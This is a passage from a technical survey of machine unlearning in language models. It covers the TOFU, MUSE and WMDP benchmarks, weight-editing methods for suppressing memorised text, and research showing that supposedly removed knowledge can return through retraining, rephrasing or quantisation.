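Selecting fewer tokens worked less well but still had a large effect. Changing one token in about fifty cut the longest match to 68. Changing every token made the model repeat words and lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by 7 per cent.

Most scores on four general tests changed by less than a percentage point. The paper describes all the losses as below 1 per cent, but Qwen 2.5 7B's score on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by about two points in both experiments.

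Obliviate suppresses recitation but leaves most of the memory in place. When the model reads the true text, the second loss keeps its predictions steady at five out of six positions, so a user who supplied the missing word each time could probably obtain the next few. The tests also used prompts of only 8 to 20 tokens. Longer prompts might recover more, since they recovered far more of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B. Russinovich and Salem say they designed the method for ordinary use, not to resist a determined attacker.

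### TOFU

*K-Bench* (2026) notes that these methods are mostly tested on three benchmarks. TOFU tests whether a model has forgotten invented people, MUSE tests for real texts, and WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge.

TOFU consists of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A developer trains a model on all 200 and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned anything about them in pretraining. GPT-4 wrote the biographies. A first draft gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and book titles full of words like "echoes" and "shadows", so Maini and colleagues specified details such as birthplaces and parents' jobs.

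For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU calculates a truth ratio:

R = (average probability of five false answers) ÷ (probability of a reworded true answer).

The probabilities are per-token averages, so long answers are not at a disadvantage. If the true answer is that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and the model gives it 0.8 but gives 0.4 to wrong answers such as romance, R is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. Forgetting should raise R to its level in the retrained reference model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distributions of R from the two models, and its p-value is the forget quality. Researchers usually treat anything above 0.05 as success. This standard is easier to meet when the model must forget two authors rather than twenty, because a test on 40 questions will miss differences that a test on 400 would detect.

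A second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, so it drops close to zero if any one of the nine does.

None of the four methods in the original paper reached a forget quality of 0.05 when the model had to forget two invented authors. When it had to forget more, the models that scored well had become unusable. Unlearning did more damage to knowledge that was closer to the target. In one run, answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, those about real authors got somewhat worse, and those about the world hardly changed.

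Methods have improved rapidly since then. NPO with a retain loss passed the test for 20 authors while preserving most of the model's utility, and after tuning it passed for 180. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reached 0.99 with two authors by training an assistant model to remember the forget set and subtracting its predictions from the original model's. *EvoMU* (2026) reports almost complete forgetting of 10 authors with strong utility.

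Recent scores are hard to compare, however, because researchers have changed how they score unlearning. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) combines memorisation, privacy and utility into one number, while *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares forgetting only among models that keep at least 95 per cent of their utility. The second rule prevents a method from scoring well by damaging the model.

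### MUSE

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of real texts, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. The model should keep other news articles in the first case and a Harry Potter fan encyclopedia in the second. Besides verbatim recall and knowledge, MUSE measures whether anyone can tell that the forgotten text was in the training data. It uses membership inference to compare the forgotten articles with similar ones that the model never saw. A privacy score near zero matches the retrained reference. A large negative score means that the model still assigns the forgotten articles unusually high probability. A large positive score means that it now assigns them unusually low probability, which also reveals that they were in the training data.

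The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on the news articles. The first, second and last score columns use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Verbatim recall of removed articles | Knowledge of removed articles | Privacy score | Knowledge of other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
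| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Subtracting an overtrained copy | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |

No method came close to the retrained reference in every column. Gradient ascent had the best privacy score only because the model could no longer answer anything. The last method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights, and here it removed almost nothing.

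NPO with a retain loss shows the difference between memorised text and knowledge most clearly, because it reduced verbatim recall far below the reference but left most of the knowledge. A version of Eldan and Russinovich's method that adjusts the model's predictions as it writes had a similar effect on Harry Potter. It reduced verbatim recall from 99.8 to 18.0, near the reference's 14.3, but reduced knowledge of the books only from 59.4 to 55.7.

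When Lee and colleagues increased the text to be forgotten from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, or removed four batches one after another, the models lost more of what they were meant to keep. This matters because deletion requests under data-protection law arrive continually and have deadlines.

In 2026, *EvoMU* found that several standard methods still severely damaged related knowledge when they made models forget the Harry Potter books, though its own method preserved much more of that knowledge.

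### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests whether a model has forgotten how to do something dangerous, without specifying which training documents taught it. Experts wrote multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry that are close to hazardous knowledge but don't disclose the most dangerous parts. The first version had 4,157 questions, and *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) gives the current number as 3,668. Each question has four options, so the aim is to reduce accuracy to 25 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing, while preserving the score on MMLU, the general test from the previous section.

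CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr 7B from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on biology and from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent on computer security, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. On the larger Yi 34B, biology fell from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent and MMLU from 72.9 to 69.0. Li and colleagues trained on biology papers and GitHub documents rather than the test questions, so the result is evidence that CUT affected knowledge of the subjects and not just answers to particular questions. They did not apply CUT to chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks.

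WMDP has no reference model retrained without the dangerous documents, and a score of 25 per cent, which is chance, may be too strict a goal. Such a model would still guess some hazardous answers correctly, as would a person who knows ordinary biology well. Reaching chance may therefore require removing harmless knowledge as well.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Li and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024. CUT preserved scores on college biology and computer science but sharply reduced them on introductory virology and computer security. Their retain set consisted of general Wikipedia articles, which didn't indicate which biology to keep. They had collected safe texts on the same subjects, but found that training on very similar material tended to restore the removed knowledge.

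MMLU covers so many subjects that losing knowledge of one barely affects the average score. To measure the loss directly, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe questions in biology and 100 in computer security, on topics closely related to the hazardous ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in biology. ELM trains a model to avoid the words an expert would choose, and SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not need the original model for comparison.

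| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, biology | Safe neighbouring topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| Zephyr 7B | ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| Zephyr 7B | NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| Zephyr 7B | SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 69.1 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
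| Llama 3 8B | RMU | 25.0 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | ELM | 33.2 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 |

RMU lowered Zephyr's score by about one point on MMLU and by 51 points on the neighbouring topics. Even the biology part of MMLU fell by only about three points, so it failed to reflect nearly all the damage. Where accuracy on hazardous knowledge dropped close to chance, accuracy on neighbouring safe knowledge did too.

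The Zephyr result for RMU is the strongest evidence, because Diamant and colleagues used the weights that RMU's developers had released, whereas they tuned RMU for Llama themselves. Other settings might have done less harm to Llama. A human expert checked the new computer security questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. Llama answered all 100 biology questions correctly before unlearning, which suggests that they were easier than the hazardous ones. A fall from 100 to 26 per cent is more striking on easy questions, but the scores don't measure expert knowledge.

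Some of the harmless knowledge that seems lost may only be suppressed. After ELM, Zephyr answered 28 per cent of the neighbouring biology questions correctly. When the prompt began with other questions and answers of the same kind, accuracy rose to 93 per cent, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights. The same prompts did not help after RMU or NPO, where accuracy was about 25 per cent. A later section covers how much hazardous knowledge can return in this way.

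### Why a good score can mislead

*Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) argues that common features of these benchmarks can make weak methods look successful. TOFU, for example, uses separate questions for forgotten and remembered authors, but a real user may mention both in one message. Its original tests also reuse the questions from training. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared set of tools for running all three benchmarks, added reworded questions because a method might otherwise block only the exact questions used in training.

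*K-Bench* objects that each benchmark tests one kind of output and counts unlearning as successful when that output no longer reveals the removed content. The objection applies least to MUSE, which measures wording, knowledge and privacy separately, and most to WMDP, where a model only has to stop choosing the correct multiple-choice answer. A model that works as an agent also writes plans, calls software and passes messages to other programs, and the removed content could appear in any of these.

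TOFU and MUSE also make it easy to find the text to remove. They give the developer a complete forget set, whereas Shilov and colleagues found thousands of near-copies of some passages in a cleaned training corpus. Both also add the unwanted text by brief fine-tuning shortly before the attempt to remove it, so a method that succeeds on them may not be able to remove a novel that appeared on thousands of web pages in the pretraining data.

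The models tested are also small. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (November 2026) compared eleven methods on TOFU using Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter model for MUSE. Llama 3.1 70B, which can recite almost all of the first Harry Potter book, is about nine times the size of the largest of these.

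## Can memorised text be located in the weights and cut out?

Unlearning by further training usually adjusts many weights, including some that have little to do with the unwanted text. Other methods first look for the weights a model uses to recite a passage, then change only those, often by setting them to zero. This would be ideal if each passage had its own weights. Experiments so far suggest that logical reasoning needs few of the weights involved in recitation, while recalling facts and doing arithmetic need more of them.

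### Small models with known memories

To test such methods, researchers need a model and a list of passages that it can recite. Few such lists are public, and the public ones are for models large enough to make experiments slow. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces TinyMem, a set of models with 418,000 to 9.6 million parameters. Some learn number sequences, such as repeated multiplication by 7, and others learn Wikipedia text.

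The researchers planted two kinds of flaw in the training data. "Noise" shifts random tokens by one, so 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11. No rule predicts the change, so a model that reproduces it must have memorised it. A "backdoor" makes a sequence repeat a single token after a trigger. This rule also works on new sequences, so removing it is closer to removing a learned behaviour than a memorised passage.

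Sakarvadia and colleagues compared 17 methods of reducing memorisation. Three are regularisers, which discourage it during the original training. Three fine-tune the finished model, and eleven search for the neurons or weights responsible and set them to zero. The table shows some of the results for a four-layer language model. Lower perplexity means better predictions of ordinary text.

| Method | Noise recited | Perplexity | Seconds | Backdoors working | Perplexity | Seconds |
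|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 56.9 | – | 100% | 63.2 | – |
| Fine-tuning on corrected passages | 0% | 74.8 | 5 | 0% | 79.9 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning on the other training text | 0% | 51.7 | 3,647 | 0% | 57.6 | 3,649 |
| Zeroing neurons chosen by activation | 0% | 58.9 | 0.6 | 100% | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| Subnet | 0% | 60.4 | 0.7 | 96.8% | 109.8 | 0.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0% | 57.2 | 93 | 0% | 71.9 | 918 |

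None of the regularisers both prevented memorisation and produced a usable language model. Fine-tuning on the rest of the training text did better than BalancedSubnet, Sakarvadia and colleagues' own method, on everything except time. They still rank BalancedSubnet first overall because the fine-tuning took about an hour. For a large model, such fine-tuning would mean repeating much of pretraining, so cutting out weights is of interest largely because it is faster.

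### Learning which weights to drop

BalancedSubnet gives every weight a score, which is random at first. In each round it zeroes a fixed number of the highest-scoring weights in every layer, then runs the reduced model on a mixture of memorised passages and ordinary text. It adjusts the scores, but not the weights themselves, to minimise

w × (loss on ordinary text) − (1 − w) × (loss on memorised passages),

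where w is a number between 0 and 1. The second term works like gradient ascent, and the first protects the model's other abilities. A weight is either kept or dropped, so its score has no useful gradient. The method gets an approximate one by ignoring the cut-off when it calculates the gradient.

Subnet, the simpler version, leaves out the term for ordinary text and so drops weights that the model needs for other purposes. Pythia 6.9B, an open model, originally reproduced 89.3 per cent of a list of known passages. BalancedSubnet reduced this to 6.5 per cent in under four minutes and raised perplexity from 19.5 to 22.7. Subnet reduced it further, to 3.2 per cent, but raised perplexity to 29.4. An older method that removes one weight at a time reached 1.4 per cent, but it took ten hours and raised perplexity to 34.6.

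### Ranking weight directions by curvature

BalancedSubnet needs a forget set. Merullo and colleagues instead looked for a general sign of memorisation in the weights, based on the curvature of the loss. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction, meaning a pattern of changes to many weights at once.

Their edit begins by running the model on about 20 million tokens of text. For each MLP matrix W, a program records the vector a that enters the matrix and the gradient g, which measures how the loss responds to changes in the matrix's output. It averages these into two covariance matrices:

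A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ.

The program then finds the eigenvectors of both. Each eigenvector vⱼ of A is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue μⱼ measures how strongly that pattern occurs. Each eigenvector uᵢ of G is a pattern in the output, and its eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the loss responds to it. Pairing them gives a set of rank-one matrices that add up to the original:

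W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The estimated curvature for each pair is λᵢμⱼ. This approximation, called K-FAC, treats the inputs and the gradients as unrelated, which makes the calculation feasible for a large model. Finally, the program ranks the pairs by curvature, keeps the highest-ranked pairs until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest.

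Suppose the two eigenvalues of G are 3 and 1, and those of A are 4 and 1. Multiplying each eigenvalue of G by each eigenvalue of A gives 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. To keep 60 per cent of the curvature, the program would retain only the pair whose product is 12. To keep 80 per cent, it would also retain the pair whose product is 4.

### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

Earlier researchers had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, since a small change to the relevant weights can spoil exact recall. This may seem to conflict with looking for memorised text in the flattest directions. Merullo and colleagues' explanation is that different passages depend on different directions.

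Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages. The loss on each passage has a curvature of 100 along a direction in the weights that affects only that passage, and a curvature of 5 along a direction that affects them all, such as one for a rule of grammar. For any single passage, its own direction is 20 times as sharp as the shared one. Averaged over all 1,000 passages, however, the curvature along each passage's own direction is only 0.1, while the shared direction still averages 5, which makes it 50 times as sharp. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the company where Merullo and colleagues work, describes flat directions as ones that matter to very few examples. That description fits memorised text, but it also fits any other knowledge the model rarely uses.

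Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the explanation on models small enough for them to calculate each layer's curvature without the K-FAC approximation. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer, accuracy on photographs was close to its maximum, but the classifier gave the memorised label for fewer than 30 per cent of the noise images. In the last layer, curvature did not separate memorisation of the noise images from classification of the photographs.

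The result also depended on the data used to estimate the curvature. In a second experiment, the researchers gave 10 per cent of the photographs wrong labels. Across the whole network, the most curved directions favoured the correct labels only when the researchers calculated the curvature from correctly labelled examples. This could be a problem for language models, because nobody has a large sample of pretraining text known to contain nothing memorised.

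### How much recitation the edit stopped

Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public. After trying various layers, they changed two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 and kept 60 per cent of the curvature. They used their usual test of 48-token continuations from the training data and added one of famous historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens. The last row shows a comparison method, singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks up a matrix without using any data and drops the parts that contribute least to it.

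| Method | Training passages recited exactly | Famous quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet suppressed the training passages well, but the model could still recite most of the quotations, which were not in the forget set. The curvature edit stopped most recitation of both. The quotations were probably harder to suppress partly because the model had to reproduce only eight tokens exactly, compared with 48 for the passages. If outputs at least three-quarters similar to the original also count as recitation, the model still recited 8.8 per cent of the training passages and 23.8 per cent of the quotations after the curvature edit.

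The rise in perplexity is a substantial drawback. The unedited 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 scored 23.2 on the same text, so by this measure the edit removed most of the advantage of having seven times as many parameters.

SVD did almost as well as the curvature edit on the 7-billion-parameter model, so curvature may not be essential for finding memorised text. Curvature helped more on the smaller model, where it left 27.7 per cent of the quotations in place, compared with 39.6 per cent for SVD. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two methods may pick out similar directions, but they did not test this directly.

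The curvature edit also cannot target specific text. A developer who used it to remove a novel would also lose famous speeches, which most users would want the model to quote correctly. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed anything, and expect that further training could bring memorised text back.

### From logic to arithmetic

The edit affected some abilities far more than others. The table gives the edited model's scores as a share of the original model's. In open-book questions, the prompt includes a text containing the answer, while in closed-book questions the model must recall the answer.

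| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

A school word problem illustrates the damage to arithmetic. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the edit, the model correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep and that it needed to add these numbers. The original model gave the correct total, 260, but the edited model gave 220. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, the model's mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 per cent. General damage to the model would probably have lowered both scores.

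Merullo and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The model may have memorised some sums outright, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other texts use. Both would lie in flat directions, so the edit cannot distinguish them. If the second explanation is right, the edit destroys some real skills along with memorised text.

The evidence for improved logic is weaker. In the one published example, the model has to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". The edited model gives the correct answer, False, but it groups the terms wrongly and makes a mistake about one of them, and the two errors cancel out.

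Accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds of fact. It changed by a few points on common kinds, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 per cent relative to the original model on the chief executives of companies. The trend is approximate because the researchers ranked the kinds of fact by an indirect measure of frequency taken from an older model.

### Changing what a neuron writes

A more targeted approach is to change a few neurons for each passage. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that the output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

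MLP output = Σ aᵢvᵢ.

The activation aᵢ is how strongly neuron i responds to the input, and the output vector vᵢ is what it adds to the model's running vector. Setting aᵢ to zero removes everything the neuron contributes, including anything unrelated to the memorised passage. Output vector editing keeps the activation and changes vᵢ so that the neuron no longer makes the passage's next word more likely. Unlike ROME, this method doesn't need a replacement fact.

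The method chooses a word in the passage, finds up to five layers that strongly raise its score, and picks up to five neurons in each. Ideally, a neuron's new output vector would lower that word's score and leave every other word's score unchanged. In OLMo-7B, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so no change can do this exactly, and the method uses the least-squares solution instead.

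How much of the requested change survives this compromise depends on the word. Hakimi and colleagues ask each neuron to push against the word 20 times as hard as it used to push for it. If c is the fraction of the change that the edit achieves, then

new push = (1 − 21c) × old push.

When c is 0.2, the neuron pushes against the word with 3.2 times its old strength, but when c is 0.03, it still pushes for the word with 37 per cent of its old strength. In tests that edited a single position in each passage, all 28 passages with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable. A version that edits several positions therefore selects the words that are easiest to suppress.

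This version left 24.5 per cent of 634 passages recoverable from OLMo-7B, with at most five changes to output vectors per passage. REVS, an earlier editing method, left 32.0 per cent recoverable after about 376 changes. Silencing the neurons that the new method had selected left 71.9 per cent. Changing output vectors therefore worked better than silencing, but part of the advantage may come from how strongly the edits act against a word, since silencing a neuron only removes its support for that word.

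Stricter testing changed these results considerably. In June 2026, Hakimi and colleagues reported suppressing up to 87.9 per cent of 6,831 memorised sequences. They had found these by giving the model the true text at every step, which makes recitation look easier than it is. When they later had the model continue from its own output, it reproduced only 634 of them. They also began to count a passage as recoverable if any of 21 attempts with different decoding methods succeeded, which put the recoverable share at 24.5 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent under greedy decoding alone.

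The edits also have side effects. They were tested on other sentences where the edited word was correct and the model had originally predicted it. Five changes spoiled 19.3 per cent of these predictions, compared with 4.1 per cent for REVS. Allowing 20 changes reduced recoverable passages to 2.1 per cent but spoiled 53.3 per cent of the predictions. With five changes per passage, perplexity rose from 16.6 by an average of 1.3 after 50 passages. After 100 passages the average rise was 53, with a range of 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. On three other models, REVS left fewer passages recoverable than this method did. Hakimi and colleagues describe their method as suppressing reproduction and do not claim that it removes the information.

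### Where the passage is stored

These edits change different layers. Merullo and colleagues changed layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, and Hakimi and colleagues made most of their changes in the last eight of OLMo-7B's 32 layers. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found that the lower layers were most involved when Pythia models memorised and forgot passages during training. Changing a small set of influential parameters, mostly in those lower layers, could stop recitation in the finished model.

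Recitation depends on attention layers as well as MLPs. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, reduced recitation while preserving how well the model predicted ordinary text. Removing heads at random sometimes reduced recitation even more, but it badly damaged the model.

A model probably needs a long chain of steps to recite a passage, and breaking any of them can stop the recitation. Successful edits in such different places are therefore weak evidence about where the passage is stored. Hase and colleagues found the same for single facts.

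Eichin and colleagues also found that updates from other training text tended to overwrite passages that appeared more than five times, so the model needed the repetition to keep them. Memorised passages with five copies or fewer lay in directions that other text hardly affected. This fits the idea that flat directions hold rare memories, and suggests that heavily repeated text, such as a famous quotation, may be harder to separate from everything else the model has learned.

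Evidence of memorisation is also uneven within a passage. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) compared the probability a model gave each token with that from a reference model that had seen less of the text. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models would give "is" a high probability, so only the digits would be evidence of memorisation. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the tenth of token positions with the largest advantage over the reference accounted for 30 to 89 per cent of the total advantage. The paper's method therefore corrects the model's internal vectors only when a detector responds strongly. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it suppresses a passage without removing it.

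### Can wording be separated from facts?

The curvature results support the view that verbatim recall and reasoning rely on partly separate weights. A model can lose most of its verbatim recall and still reason from a text in its prompt, which would be impossible if every ability used the same weights equally. But part of this difference may come from which weights the researchers edited. They changed only the MLPs, and the model uses attention to carry information from the prompt.

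Factual recall is much harder to separate from recitation, and Bernstein and colleagues' mathematics suggests why rare facts are the most exposed. They analysed a linear model with r informative features and d "barcode" features, which carry no general information but help the model fit wrong labels in particular training examples. The barcode features have a variance of 1. With n training examples, an informative feature blends in with them if its variance is below

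1 + √(d ÷ (n − r)).

With 100 barcode features and n − r equal to 400, the threshold is 1.5. An edit that drops the flattest directions would then discard a useful feature with a variance of 1.4 along with the noise. A fact that few texts mention may be lost in the same way, though a linear model is only a loose guide to a transformer.

Edits of this kind look more successful in image classifiers, where researchers can ensure that the memorised content is wrong. Merullo and colleagues trained one on data in which 10 per cent of the labels were random. Their edit cut recall of those labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. In a language model, much of what lies in the flat directions is true and useful, so removing it does some harm.

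Merullo and colleagues tested recitation and factual recall on different material. A more direct test would ask the model about facts in the passages it can no longer recite. Without that test, a novelist cannot tell whether the edit removed only a book's wording or its plot as well. Someone who wants a private address removed does want the model to lose a rare fact, but the curvature edit cannot single out that address from the other rare facts in the model. Developers may get a cleaner separation by building it in during training, which a later section covers.

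## Does the removed content come back?

Content that a model no longer produces may still be in its weights, and researchers have brought it back by training the model a little further, storing its weights less precisely, asking it the same question many times or continuing the conversation. They also look for traces of the content in the model's internal vectors. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined an early case, the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. They found that it answered questions about the books roughly as well as the original model, and that its internal vectors represented the knowledge comparably well.

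Recovery is convincing evidence that the content was still in the model only if a model that never had the content fails the same test. Such a model can guess some answers and may learn others from the test itself.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) count the fact as removed if the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation, had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

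I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the true answer, θ is the original weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate it for a large model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test that stands in for it.

One test uses facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. The developer makes the model unlearn all of them. A tester then retrains the model on four-fifths of the facts and asks it about the remaining fifth. The retraining could not have taught the model those answers, so if they return, they must have survived in the weights.

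Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B, retraining on 628 facts and testing on 157. Besides the years, they used questions from MMLU and WMDP that they had chosen or filtered for low overlap. They compared gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU (which scrambles internal vectors) and training on wrong answers, each tuned to cost the model no more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on other questions. On the held-out facts they calculated

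recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88 per cent with all three methods. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on other questions to 25 per cent, accuracy on the years was high again after retraining.

The recovery rate doesn't correct for lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65 per cent on four-option questions and the unlearned one returned to 57.2 per cent, the rate would be 88 per cent. Guessing alone would score about 25 per cent, and subtracting that from both scores would lower the rate to 32.2 ÷ 40, or about 80 per cent, which is still most of the knowledge.

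Deeb and Roger also invented people with random birth years and fine-tuned the model on them. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2 per cent after the retraining, not far above chance. After RMU, the retraining brought back most of the answers. This is the cleanest evidence in the study, because the control makes it unlikely that the model guessed the answers or learned them from the retraining. After the other two methods, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, which a model that knew nothing might also reach. Facts added by brief fine-tuning, as in TOFU and MUSE, may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

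To check that the test can detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger stored invented birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell to 35 per cent, then quickly returned to 83 per cent after retraining. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might still pass the test. The test also cannot assess the removal of a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

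### Could the test have taught the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested whether retraining a model on some TOFU facts improves its accuracy on others. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 of them. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so it could not have already known about these authors, yet its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. This is probably because regularities in the biographies, which GPT-4 wrote, make the right option easier to guess. A rise in accuracy after relearning on TOFU is therefore weak evidence that removed facts have come back, unless it exceeds the rise in a model with no earlier training on the authors.

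How much knowledge appears to return also depends on the question format. Feng and colleagues tried to draw out WMDP biology knowledge by placing a computer-optimised string of 100 tokens before each question. Accuracy reached 53.9 per cent when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3 per cent when the model had to write out its answer. Similarly, retraining an NPO model restored its ability to choose the right letter but not its preference for the full text of the right answer. The model may have regained the ability to pick letters without being able to state the hazardous fact.

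They also suggest that the optimised string might itself contain the answers. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, 100 tokens can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Specifying 55 per cent of the answers to some 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the string could just hold them, though this doesn't show that it did. The search for the string used fewer than ten questions, but the original model's internal vectors also guided it and could have passed on other information.

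Retraining on a very small set is less likely to teach the model the answers anew. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which retraining on five examples from outside the forget set raised the WMDP biology accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning. Five examples cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the knowledge must have been in the model already. Feng and colleagues ask testers to state how much information a test could add to the model and to report results in several answer formats.

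### Harmless text with familiar sentences

Content can also return by accident when a customer fine-tunes an unlearned model on harmless text. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested that the main danger was text on the same topic as the removed content. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so models trained for more steps on some than on others. When the number of steps was equal, on-topic text lost most of its advantage. In the Harry Potter test, even "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the books.

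Yoon and colleagues suspected that sentence structure was more important. They made a model unlearn TOFU authors and tested whether it could still give an author's full name from a birthplace and date of birth. They then retrained it on one of two sets: other questions about the same authors, or the full-name question about different authors. They measured how alike two texts were as

similarity = 1 − (fewest single-character edits that turn one text into the other) ÷ (length of the longer text).

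The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for questions about the same authors and 0.45 for questions with the same wording about other authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the questions about the same authors restored no names, even though those questions contained the names. Retraining on the full-name question about other authors brought the forgotten names back within a few steps. A model could hardly guess a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti in full, so the names must have survived in the weights.

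The comparison may exaggerate the role of structure. Questions about the same authors tend to ask for a detail given the name, while the test asks for the name given details. Berglund and colleagues' work on reversed facts suggests that training on those questions would help little with the test in any case.

Yoon and colleagues argue that unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard wording. Nearly all the answers begin "The full name of the author is", and as unlearning went on, the loss on these words rose faster than the loss on the names. Retraining on the same sentence pattern makes the opening probable again, and the name follows. They therefore used GPT-4o to rephrase the questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps on this varied set, no names came back. The model also kept more of what it should, with an average score of 0.31 on the remaining invented authors, compared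 with 0.16 without the rephrasing. Questions are easy to rephrase, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for a novel, where the wording itself has to be removed.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this routine step can undo unlearning. In its simplest form, quantisation to N bits replaces a weight w with

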